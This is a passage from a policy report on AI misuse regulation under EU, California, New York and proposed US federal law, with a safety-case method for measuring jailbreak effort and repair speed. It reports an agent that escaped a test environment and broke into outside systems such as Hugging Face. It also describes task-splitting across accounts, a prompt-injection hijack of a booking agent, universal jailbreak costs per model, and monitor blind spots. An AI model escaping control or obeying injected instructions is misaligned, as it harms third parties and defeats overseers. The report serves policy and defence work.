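The Code's Safety and Security chapter can reasonably be read as requiring providers to monitor for misuse across a user's sessions, at least for the most capable models. Under its opening principles, appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology. In Isak and Dressman's test, monitors that combined a user's sessions caught far more attacks than one that judged each session alone.

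OpenAI and Anthropic already keep some information from earlier conversations. The Code also requires developers to consider known failures of their safeguards, and Anthropic has reported one involving tasks split into smaller parts. A signatory that still assessed each message to its strongest model separately would struggle to justify that as appropriate.

But the wording can be read in different ways. The chapter requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods for evaluating models and estimating risks, but safety mitigations only have to be "appropriate", which can mean accepted best practice. The drafters could have used the stricter standard for both. Measures must also be proportionate to the risk and compatible with other EU law, including privacy law. A developer could fairly object that published monitors still flag too many harmless customers.

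A stronger argument starts from the testing rules, because the state-of-the-art standard does apply to tests of safeguards. Researchers now have simulated attackers that split tasks, remember refusals and change their approach, so a fixed list of single prompts is hard to describe as state of the art. If a developer's safeguards fail when tested against these attackers, the developer can't rely on those safeguards to call the risk acceptable. It has to restrict the model or protect it better before going ahead.

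Monitoring whole accounts would be an obvious improvement, but the developer could instead limit the dangerous capability to verified users. On this reading, the Code requires account-level monitoring only indirectly, and only where controlling a systemic risk depends on it.

In its reasons for incident reporting, the chapter notes that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident. Developers therefore need ways to keep track of it beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with zero data retention, though the chapter doesn't forbid it. Records in customer-controlled storage, which OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, might be enough if investigators can access them after an incident.

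Even on the most generous reading, the chapter doesn't help against attackers whose accounts nobody can connect or who move to another company's model. It encourages developers to cooperate on assessing and reducing risks but doesn't require them to warn each other about users they have banned.

### Companies that build and use agents

The safety chapter applies to model providers, and most companies that build agents are not model providers. Even a company that modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

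Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a hosted model. A dishonest hotel owner hides instructions in a room description, and the agent sends the owner other guests' passport details. Travel booking is not one of the high-risk areas, so Article 15 would probably not require the company to make its agent resistant to this, even after December 2027. The model's developer has to monitor the model within its own products, but not specifically within the travel company's. Data-protection law would still apply to the leak, but the AI Act would not specifically require the travel company to prevent the hijacking, even though the company chose the agent's tools and gave it access to the passports.

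Deployers of high-risk systems have only light duties. Article 26 requires them to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs, but not to anticipate new kinds of misuse such as hijacking. Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that these duties are so light, because deployers decide which tools and permissions an agent gets and so have perhaps the greatest ability to control it.

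Information also moves poorly between these companies. Model developers must give builders a good understanding of what a model can and can't do, but according to the article, builders have few ways to demand more detail. A builder may know who its customers are and what its agent did to them, while the model's developer can compare traffic from many builders, but neither has both kinds of information. The Code requires developers to tell builders about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents, but a developer may never hear about a suspected hijacking that does no serious harm.

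A better rule would depend on what an agent can do rather than on its intended sector. It could make any company whose agent can send out personal data or move money keep records of the agent's tool calls for a fixed period, require confirmation for the riskiest calls, and report suspected hijacking to the model's developer. This would cover the travel company without adding much work for someone whose agent only summarises documents.

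### A proposal for real-time monitoring

*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a July paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, argues that the EU needs to respond faster. It calls for a real-time monitoring strategy, investment in AI defences and less dependence on American models. It also argues that existing cybersecurity frameworks assume human adversaries, identifiable operators and attacks that proceed in sequence, and will struggle with agents that run continuously and in large numbers.

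One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Within days it had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, but only about 17,000 people controlled them. A monitor that judged each account separately would have split the average operator's activity into nearly 90 pieces.

Real-time monitoring would address the problem that evaluations happen only at intervals, and it is one of the few measures that might be quick enough for an attack lasting hours. Deciding who would do it is harder, because public authorities cannot directly see the traffic on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. They could instead look for signs of attack on the networks of likely victims, such as hospitals and power companies. This would also catch attackers who use open-weight models.

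Alternatively, the EU could require developers to monitor traffic and send alerts to the authorities. This would give more warning, but it would also pass on many false alarms about innocent people's private work. Requiring developers to report only suspected attacks in progress on critical infrastructure seems more practical. They already have to report serious disruption of such infrastructure within two days, so this would mean reporting earlier and on weaker evidence.

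Dependence on American companies complicates any such plan. When Csernatoni and Pawlak were writing, a US export-control directive had effectively disabled two of Anthropic's models for all customers. European defenders who built their monitoring on an American model could lose access to it at short notice.

### Guidance and enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". It explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, so agents are not a separate legal category. A model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as having systemic risk. The page lists the parts of the Code that deal with agents, which concern tools, autonomy, human oversight and interaction with other AI systems.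 It doesn't mention accounts, sessions or task splitting. The AI Office has invited bids for technical work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

The EU's final transparency guidelines mention agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), but those rules are about telling people when they are dealing with AI. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists other guidelines the Commission planned for 2026, including on the high-risk requirements and on incident reports by providers of high-risk systems. These would be a natural place to explain what Articles 9 and 15 require of someone who builds an agent.

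The drafting experts recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Even on that schedule, attackers would change their methods far faster than the Code was updated. The AI Office could act sooner by publishing guidance on how to interpret the existing text, which the experts also recommended. For instance, it could state that "adversarial pressure" includes splitting a task across sessions.

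Enforcement has begun with formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 providers and dealt with either safety or copyright. In September, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

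The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may bear on monitoring. The Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen, listed "monitoring how models are used" among their subjects, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. But the incidents that prompted the requests involved agents that broke into outside organisations on their own during the summer, not customers misusing agents. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents.

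The AI Office may have difficulty judging the answers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), while the Code's drafters had supported a safety unit of 100. The Office also depends on companies to disclose incidents. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post.

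National authorities, which will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems and their deployers, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact, seven months after the deadline.

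## California's frontier AI law and the federal bills

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, so California, New York and Illinois have enacted their own laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, the first of the three, deals with catastrophes, but its definition of the term excludes most of the misuse that Talos and the AI companies have recorded.

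### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the broader SB 1047. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and excludes models trained with less computing, however capable their agents are. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

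A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it identifies and responds to serious incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. But the company chooses its own safeguards, so it could comply whether it checks each message separately or checks whole accounts.

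The developer publishes a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The full statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lets the Attorney General seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. That is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that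 counts as large. The penalty also applies to a developer that breaks its own framework, so a company that promises to monitor accounts for catastrophic misuse has to do it, though it may respond by promising less.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

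1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
3. evade the control of its developer or user

A critical safety incident is mainly harm caused by such a risk materializing. The term also covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An attack that a company catches while it is still being prepared will usually not qualify, because the harm has not happened yet.

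"Single incident" refers to the harm, not the requests that led to it. Someone who spreads work on a weapon over 200 innocent-looking sessions and releases it once has still caused one incident, so splitting up the task does not by itself put the misuse outside the law.

An exclusion elsewhere in the definition could do so. The law doesn't count risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. If someone splits a task well, each answer may be in a textbook even though the assembled plan isn't available anywhere. A developer could then argue that none of its model's answers counts. The statute doesn't specify whether to judge the answers separately or together, but only judging them together makes sense against someone who splits tasks.

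### One large attack and several hundred small frauds

Suppose an extortion group uses an agent to attack a company that handles payments for thousands of shops. The agent runs on a large developer's model that SB 53 covers. It works alone for a weekend, moves customers' money and destroys the records, causing $1.4 billion in losses. This is a cyberattack carried out without human supervision, and the damage from this one incident is well above the law's threshold.

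Suppose one person uses the same model to run 400 frauds over eight months, taking an average of $6,000 from each victim. The developer bans the person's account about every ten days, and each time the person works out what led to the ban, opens a new account and changes the method. In total, the person uses 25 accounts and takes $2.4 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | The payments attack | The 400 frauds |
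|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must describe how the developer manages risks of this kind | Need not mention them |
| Transparency report | Summarises the developer's assessment of such risks | Lists general restrictions on use, which probably forbid fraud |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for failing to report or breaking the framework | None |

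The $1 billion threshold excludes these frauds however "single incident" is read, because their combined losses are less than a four-hundredth of that amount. The wording would matter for a campaign whose total losses passed the threshold. At $6,000 each, 200,000 frauds would cost victims $1.2 billion, and an automated operation might eventually manage that many. The statute doesn't define "incident". A prosecutor could call the whole campaign one incident, since one operator ran it with one agent and one plan. The developer's lawyers would argue that frauds against 200,000 victims on different dates are separate incidents, which is probably the more natural reading.

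The human supervision condition may exclude more misuse than the counting does. It applies to cyberattacks and thefts but not to weapons, and it doesn't require the supervising human to be well-meaning. If a member of the extortion group checked on the agent every few hours and approved each break-in, the developer could argue that the attack had meaningful human oversight and that it owed no report, although the damage would be the same. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people approved the break-ins and the use of the most sensitive passwords, which alone would probably put the campaign outside the definition.

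The definition fits an adaptive adversary especially badly. The campaign is hard to stop because the fraudster steps in after every ban, but doing so is human intervention. The law would more easily cover a fully automated campaign that adjusted itself than one run by a clever person.

### Whether the law should cover fraud

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it was never meant for fraud. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2025) presented it as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies, and the statute's findings concern catastrophic risks and avoiding burdens on smaller companies. Fraud and hacking are already crimes, and SB 53 leaves other laws in force. Congress also has separate bills on AI-enabled fraud, including the AI Fraud Accountability Act, which would prohibit using AI to impersonate someone with intent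 to defraud (Steptoe, *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, 2026).

The law also has a practical advantage. If each of Anthropic's account bans in the first half of 2026 had produced an incident report, an emergency office would have received about 63,000 reports a day from that company alone and could not have picked out the serious ones.

This is a good defence of the high threshold, but it works less well for the rest of the definition. Punishing a fraudster under criminal law doesn't inform the state that one person has got past the same company's safeguards 25 times, which only the developer can know. A concern with catastrophe also doesn't explain why losing $1.2 billion in one weekend should count when losing the same amount over a year should not. SB 1047 would have counted a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure together. The legislature could restore this approach by adding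 "or a series of related incidents" to the present definition, and it could drop the supervision condition when the human supervisor is the attacker. Neither change would bring in the 400 frauds, so the number of reports would stay small.

The law's updating procedure is unlikely to produce these changes. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions, but these only determine which models and developers the law covers. They do not include the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, and the legislature would still have to act on any recommendation.

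The one real test of the thresholds so far involved an agent acting on its own, not a malicious customer. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Wiener called a mistake. The statute counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

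### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act would treat the two hypothetical cases in much the same way. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it takes effect as amended on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the original text with California's wording, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the reference to a single incident.

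New York's law differs from California's mainly in its reporting deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report after determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York officials would therefore learn of the payments attack, though not the frauds, up to 12 days before California officials did, which could help other payment companies protect themselves. New York's law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

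Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of an incident, and neither law sets a standard for how hard the developer must look for one. A company that keeps no record across sessions may take months to discover an incident and still report it on time.

### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

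| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |

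The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) explained that the draft would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law. The draft also contained a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that the bar on state laws made it harmful overall. The FRONTIER Act has no such bar on stronger state laws. However, if it keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk, it will extend the single-incident problem nationwide.

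In July, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a version that included independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments", with duties that depended on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Ongoing assessment is the part most likely to reveal that attackers have changed their methods since a model's release, but how much it reveals would depend on what the verifiers look at. An auditor who can open test accounts whenever a new evasion appears will find out more than one who reads the company's documents once a year.

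Supporters argue that independent verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. Capitol Releases carries a statement from Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that backed the July bill. He argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could lead verifiers to adopt new tests quickly, but it could also make them lenient if developers choose their own verifier. The regulator would then have to check how many failures each verifier misses.

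The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, amounts to a licensing system. Before approving a model, the government could require evidence that its safeguards hold against an attacker who splits tasks and remembers refusals. But if attackers find a new method after a model is approved, the regulator would not learn of it through the approval process until the company sought approval for its next model.

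The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The outline its sponsors published in November added incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Jacobs described the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

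Of the three, this draft seems the most likely to reveal misuse that changes after release, because government staff would already be inside the company when it changed. But Hashim and colleagues describe the evaluators' job as testing models before deployment, so the evaluators may never see what customers are doing with the current model. To notice adaptive misuse, they would also need access to the developer's monitoring results, its ban records and the evasions it has found since release.

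The draft's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, evaluators might not start work until September 2028. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though only one Republican formally supports it. The executive branch is moving faster on external evaluation. A White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

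### Liability for what agents do

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Liability helps against adversaries who change their methods, because a victim can sue even if no regulator foresaw the method or the harm. It also gives developers a reason to look for new evasions before they lead to costly lawsuits.

How much misuse this would cover depends on whose intention counts. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a clear case, since neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have wanted it. A hijacked agent is a less clear case, because the attacker intended the action but the agent's user and developer didn't. When a customer deliberately uses an agent for fraud, the agent does what its user wants, so the developer would argue that the rule doesn't apply. Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would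 make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Even a broad rule would do little for the 400 fraud victims. Each lost about $6,000, which is hardly worth a lawsuit against an AI company, and most would never learn that an AI agent was involved. To sue together, they would have to find each other, and the records that connect them belong to the company they would be suing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of another blueprint for federal rules, which relies on liability to enforce its other duties but doesn't specify the legal standard.

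### Disclosure, approval and inspection compared

Of these approaches, disclosure requires the least extra work from developers. Large developers already publish long safety documents for their models, and SB 53 accepts those as transparency reports. Companies can also fix a safeguard right away without seeking approval. The main objection is that disclosure covers only problems that the company has noticed and that the law defines as serious.

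Other developers may also be slow to learn of an incident. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and other developers may see only an anonymised summary that the state publishes each year, starting in 2027. If one company reported a new evasion in February 2027, its competitors might first read about it in January 2028, unless the state warned them sooner. Requiring a short technical alert to be circulated among developers would cost little and be far more useful to them than the annual summary.

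Approval before release takes more money and time, because the government needs skilled testers and companies have to wait. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement's effectiveness would depend on whether the agency had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, compared with the $15 million it had then.

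Money does not solve the problem of timing. If testers spend one month on a model that then stays on sale for ten, attackers have ten times as long to work on it, and Wei and colleagues showed how cheaply attackers can improve an agent. Approval could also slow repairs if developers had to apply again after each change to their safeguards. A sensible law would let developers tighten safeguards immediately and tell the regulator afterwards.

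The case for approval before release is much stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can monitor or recall a downloaded copy. People will remove the model's safeguards, so testers should check before release whether it is safe without them.

Continuing inspection suits hosted models better, since inspectors can change their tests when attackers change their methods. It needs permanent staff, but the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier labs. It suggests that with so few, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Assigning 20 inspectors to each lab, at a full cost of $300,000 a person, would cost $30 million a year, less than a third of the sum in the June draft. Hiring 100 people with the right skills would be harder than funding them, because the labs would also like to employ them.

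The main objection to inspection is privacy. People ask AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and few would want a government official to read the answers. An inspector with access to everyone's conversations would also be an attractive target for foreign spies. Inspectors could avoid most of these problems by examining the monitor instead of customers' conversations. They could use planted test accounts to count the attacks the monitor misses, and ask to see how the company handled known evasions. They would need real conversations only to investigate a serious incident, and the law could require a court order for that.

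For hosted models, Congress would do best to combine this kind of inspection with fast incident reports, and to reserve approval for releases that nobody can reverse. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, if its evaluators keep testing a model's safeguards after release. Inspection would still cover only the companies where the inspectors work, so they would miss the next fraud if the fraudster opened the 26th account with a small foreign provider or downloaded a model instead.

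## A proposal to measure the effort misuse takes and the speed of repair

California and New York set deadlines for reporting a serious incident, but neither sets one for repairing the safeguard that failed. A repair deadline only makes sense if someone can tell how well a safeguard works while attackers keep changing their methods. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, May 2025) describes a way to measure this. Three of the six researchers worked at UK AISI.

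A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. In the example, a hypothetical company has an AI assistant that would give dangerous help if it had no safeguards. The company has to show that getting past its safeguards takes more time than most would-be attackers are willing to spend, but it doesn't have to prove that nobody can do it.

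### How testers measure evasion cost

Experts first write a set of requests that covers what an attacker would need to ask. Testers then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant. The company scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected assistant's answer). For each tester, it plots the requests answered against the evasion cost, which is the time the tester spent evading the safeguards.

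The testers can reword a request, split it into parts and combine pieces of answers from any number of conversations. Blocking a request with a filter that reads single messages therefore doesn't count as a success if a tester can get the same answer in several pieces. Testers can also look for evasion methods on social media or buy them on black markets, as a real attacker could.

The company tells a tester when a ban would have happened and adds time to the tester's score, because testers who were really banned would spend much of their time opening new accounts. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to open accounts despite the identity checks. If a replacement account takes three days and a tester would have lost five accounts, the company adds 15 days. Testers can't legally use a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much time that would save.

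Researchers have measured how much effort it takes to evade safeguards on real models, though they have not built the rest of the safety case. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Its expert testers took 10 minutes to find a way to get harmful biology answers from one model and more than seven hours for the other. Both methods were "universal jailbreaks", which work on a wide range of harmful requests, and the institute has found at least one in every system it has tested. Biology is among the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies reports that evasion took five hours for biology but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

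In *AI Security Leaderboard*, written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured in dollars how much effort misuse takes. In July 2026 they tried 1,000 random combinations of mostly public evasion techniques on each of four models. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of harmful requests in at least one of five areas, including biology and hacking. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the random combinations was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, nor were another 500 that experts chose.

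The FAR.AI tests left out attacks that change in response to the model's answers, so they measure the cost to an attacker who doesn't adapt. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might still fail against an attacker who does. The dollar figures also come from random search, in which most attempts are wasted. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts chose.

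*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of agents that users lead into illicit tasks over several turns, counts how many strategies an attacker tries before the first success. If S is that number for a given harmful aim, the survival curve is

Sur(s) = Pr(S > s),

the probability that the agent is still unbroken after s strategies. Suppose two agents both fail on half of the harmful aims within ten strategies. One fails on the first strategy each time, while the other holds out until the tenth. Their final failure rates are the same, but the curves show that the second agent takes ten times as much effort to break.

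### From effort to expected harm

An evasion cost of seven hours means little until someone compares it with how long attackers persist. Clymer and colleagues do this with what they call an uplift model. Its variables are:

- a, the expected number of misuse attempts in a year
- D, the expected damage from each success
- f_T(t), the probability density of the time t that an attacker is willing to spend
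- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t), the probability that an attempt lasting t succeeds with no assistant, with the unprotected assistant and with the protected one
- Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day to the unprotected assistant
- E(r), the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests

The uplift from the protected assistant is the risk with it minus the risk without it:

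U = R_post − R_none,

where R_post = aD ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt and R_none = aD ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt.

The paper prints p_pre in the formula for R_none, but this must be a slip, because its definitions call for p_none. The evasion cost enters through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Without safeguards, an attacker can make r requests in r/Q days. Safeguards delay the same progress by E(r) days, and many attackers will have given up by then.

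Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and each success does 1 unit of damage. Half of the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 100. Evading the safeguards adds 70 days to every 30 days of work, so an attacker who persists for 100 days gets as far as they would in 30 days with the unprotected assistant.

| | Chance of success in 30 days | Chance of success in 100 days | Expected harm per year |
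|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 1 |
| Unprotected assistant | 4% | 10% | 7 |
| Protected assistant | 0% | 4% | 2 |

The unprotected assistant has an uplift of 6 units a year, and the safeguards cut this to 1, although every attacker can get past them eventually.

Taken literally, the formula can give a negative uplift. If evasion took years, an attacker who kept using the assistant would do worse than one who never used it, but a real attacker would stop using it and try something else.

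### Three policies and a month to react

A test before release can't settle the matter, because far more people look for evasions afterwards. The hypothetical company therefore follows three policies:

1. It tests the assistant's abilities and safeguards before release, and releases it only if the estimated risk is below a set threshold.
2. It keeps testing for as long as the assistant is in use. Testers may spend months on the search, and a public bounty programme can supply some of them.
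3. If a test predicts that the risk will pass the threshold, the company improves the safeguards or restricts access within one month, before that happens.

Because a correction can take a month, the company has to forecast the risk a month ahead. Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary and use it to stand in for however long a real developer would need. Their example company also updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly found evasions, so the month applies only to failures that these updates don't fix.

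To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, the paper simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With its example numbers, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold because attackers need time to use the AI's help, so a company that responds within a month would be in time. That response would be too late for misuse that takes only a few days, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open question.

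The result also depends on the assumptions that attempts arrive at a steady rate, don't affect each other and never succeed in under two weeks. Attackers are assumed to ask the protected assistant for the same things in the same order as they would ask an unprotected one, and to gain nothing from more than a fixed number of answers a day. The assistant is assumed to affect the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose its numbers so that any error overstates the risk.

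### What a slow repair costs

A simpler calculation shows why regulators might care about response time, meaning the time between the appearance of a working evasion and its repair. Suppose misuse of a model causes 1 unit of expected harm a year while its safeguards work and 10 units a year while they are broken. If they are broken for d days, the expected harm for the year is

H = 1 × (365 − d)/365 + 10 × d/365 = 1 + 9d/365.

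One failure that the developer repairs in 30 days gives about 1.74 units for the year. A repair within a day gives about 1.02.

The difference grows with the number of failures. Twelve failures of 30 days each would leave the safeguards broken for nearly the whole year and bring the harm to about 9.9 units. Twelve failures of one day each would bring it to 1.3. A regulator could also set a limit on harm and calculate how long the safeguards could be broken. With a limit of 1.5 units a year, they could be broken for about 20 days in total. A developer whose safeguards failed once could take almost three weeks to repair them, while one whose safeguards failed every month would have less than two days for each repair.

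This calculation assumes that harm rises as soon as the safeguards fail. That is too pessimistic for a weapons project that takes months, but more realistic for an agent that can break into a company's systems in an afternoon. Repair deadlines should therefore depend on how fast the harm can happen. A month might be enough for some biological threats, but hacking would require a deadline of hours or days, along with automatic checks that block an agent's most dangerous actions.

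A response-time rule would have to specify when the clock starts. If it started when the developer discovered an evasion, as it does for incident reports in California and New York, a developer that took 25 days to notice an evasion and five to fix it would meet a five-day deadline, and developers would have a reason not to look for evasions. Regulators could instead start the clock at the earliest example in the developer's logs, since they usually can't know when an attacker first found the evasion. They could also have testers use a new evasion on the live service and time how long the developer takes to notice and repair it.

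The rule would also need to define "broken". UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so under a strict definition all safeguards would always be broken. A more workable definition would be based on how much effort evasion takes. The repair period could start when the easiest known evasion takes less than a set amount of effort, such as five hours of an expert's time for biology, and end when new tests show that evasion again takes more than that. Blocking the exact wording of one evasion wouldn't count as a repair if testers could get it working again in ten minutes with a small change.

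A developer that can't repair a safeguard in time could switch off the capability or limit it to approved users. A tight deadline could encourage developers to block everything that looks remotely suspicious, so they should have to report the false-positive rate before and after each repair. A regulator could then see how much harmless work the repair has stopped.

### Shared evasions, better attackers and uncertain numbers

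Evasion can look like it takes a lot of effort even when most attackers put in almost none. If one person spends seven hours finding an evasion and shares it with 99 others, the average is about four minutes each. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by letting testers use published and purchased evasions. The company in their example also pays people who report evasions, and buys evasions on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. But the company may take months to discover an evasion that circulates in a private group.

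Sharing also undermines two of the simulation's assumptions. The first is that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, but an easy, well-publicised method could attract people who would otherwise never have tried. The second is that attempts are independent, which they aren't when many attackers rely on the same evasion. The simulation's estimate of average annual harm might still be about right, but the worst years would be much worse than it predicts.

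The testers may be less skilled than the people they are meant to represent. The paper recommends hiring them for their skill, paying large bonuses for successful evasions and making sure they own no shares in the company. Testers recruited this way would probably outdo a typical novice. But the public includes many skilled people with no wish to do harm who enjoy breaking safeguards and publishing the results, so a company with 20 testers is competing with the best of all its users.

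The model covers only novices, whom the paper defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It leaves out the state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign and the skilled people behind Hephaestus. It also assumes that no attempt succeeds in under two weeks, which excludes most of the extortion and data theft in Anthropic's reports. A developer that cited a safety case like this as evidence about professional hackers would be misusing it.

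The inputs are uncertain too. Large-scale attacks by novices are rare, so estimates of how many people will try and how long they will spend come mainly from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that very cautious estimates could cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. For a regulator, the effort evasion takes and the response time are the most useful parts of the proposal, because testers can measure both without knowing how many people want to build a weapon.

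### Rescorla's objection

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft dated 26 July, makes a more basic objection. He argues that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical, however carefully developers measure their safeguards. The argument runs as follows:

1. Safeguards on hosted models are only modestly effective. Users can phrase a request in endless ways and models behave unpredictably, so developers and attackers are in an arms race that is unlikely to end soon.
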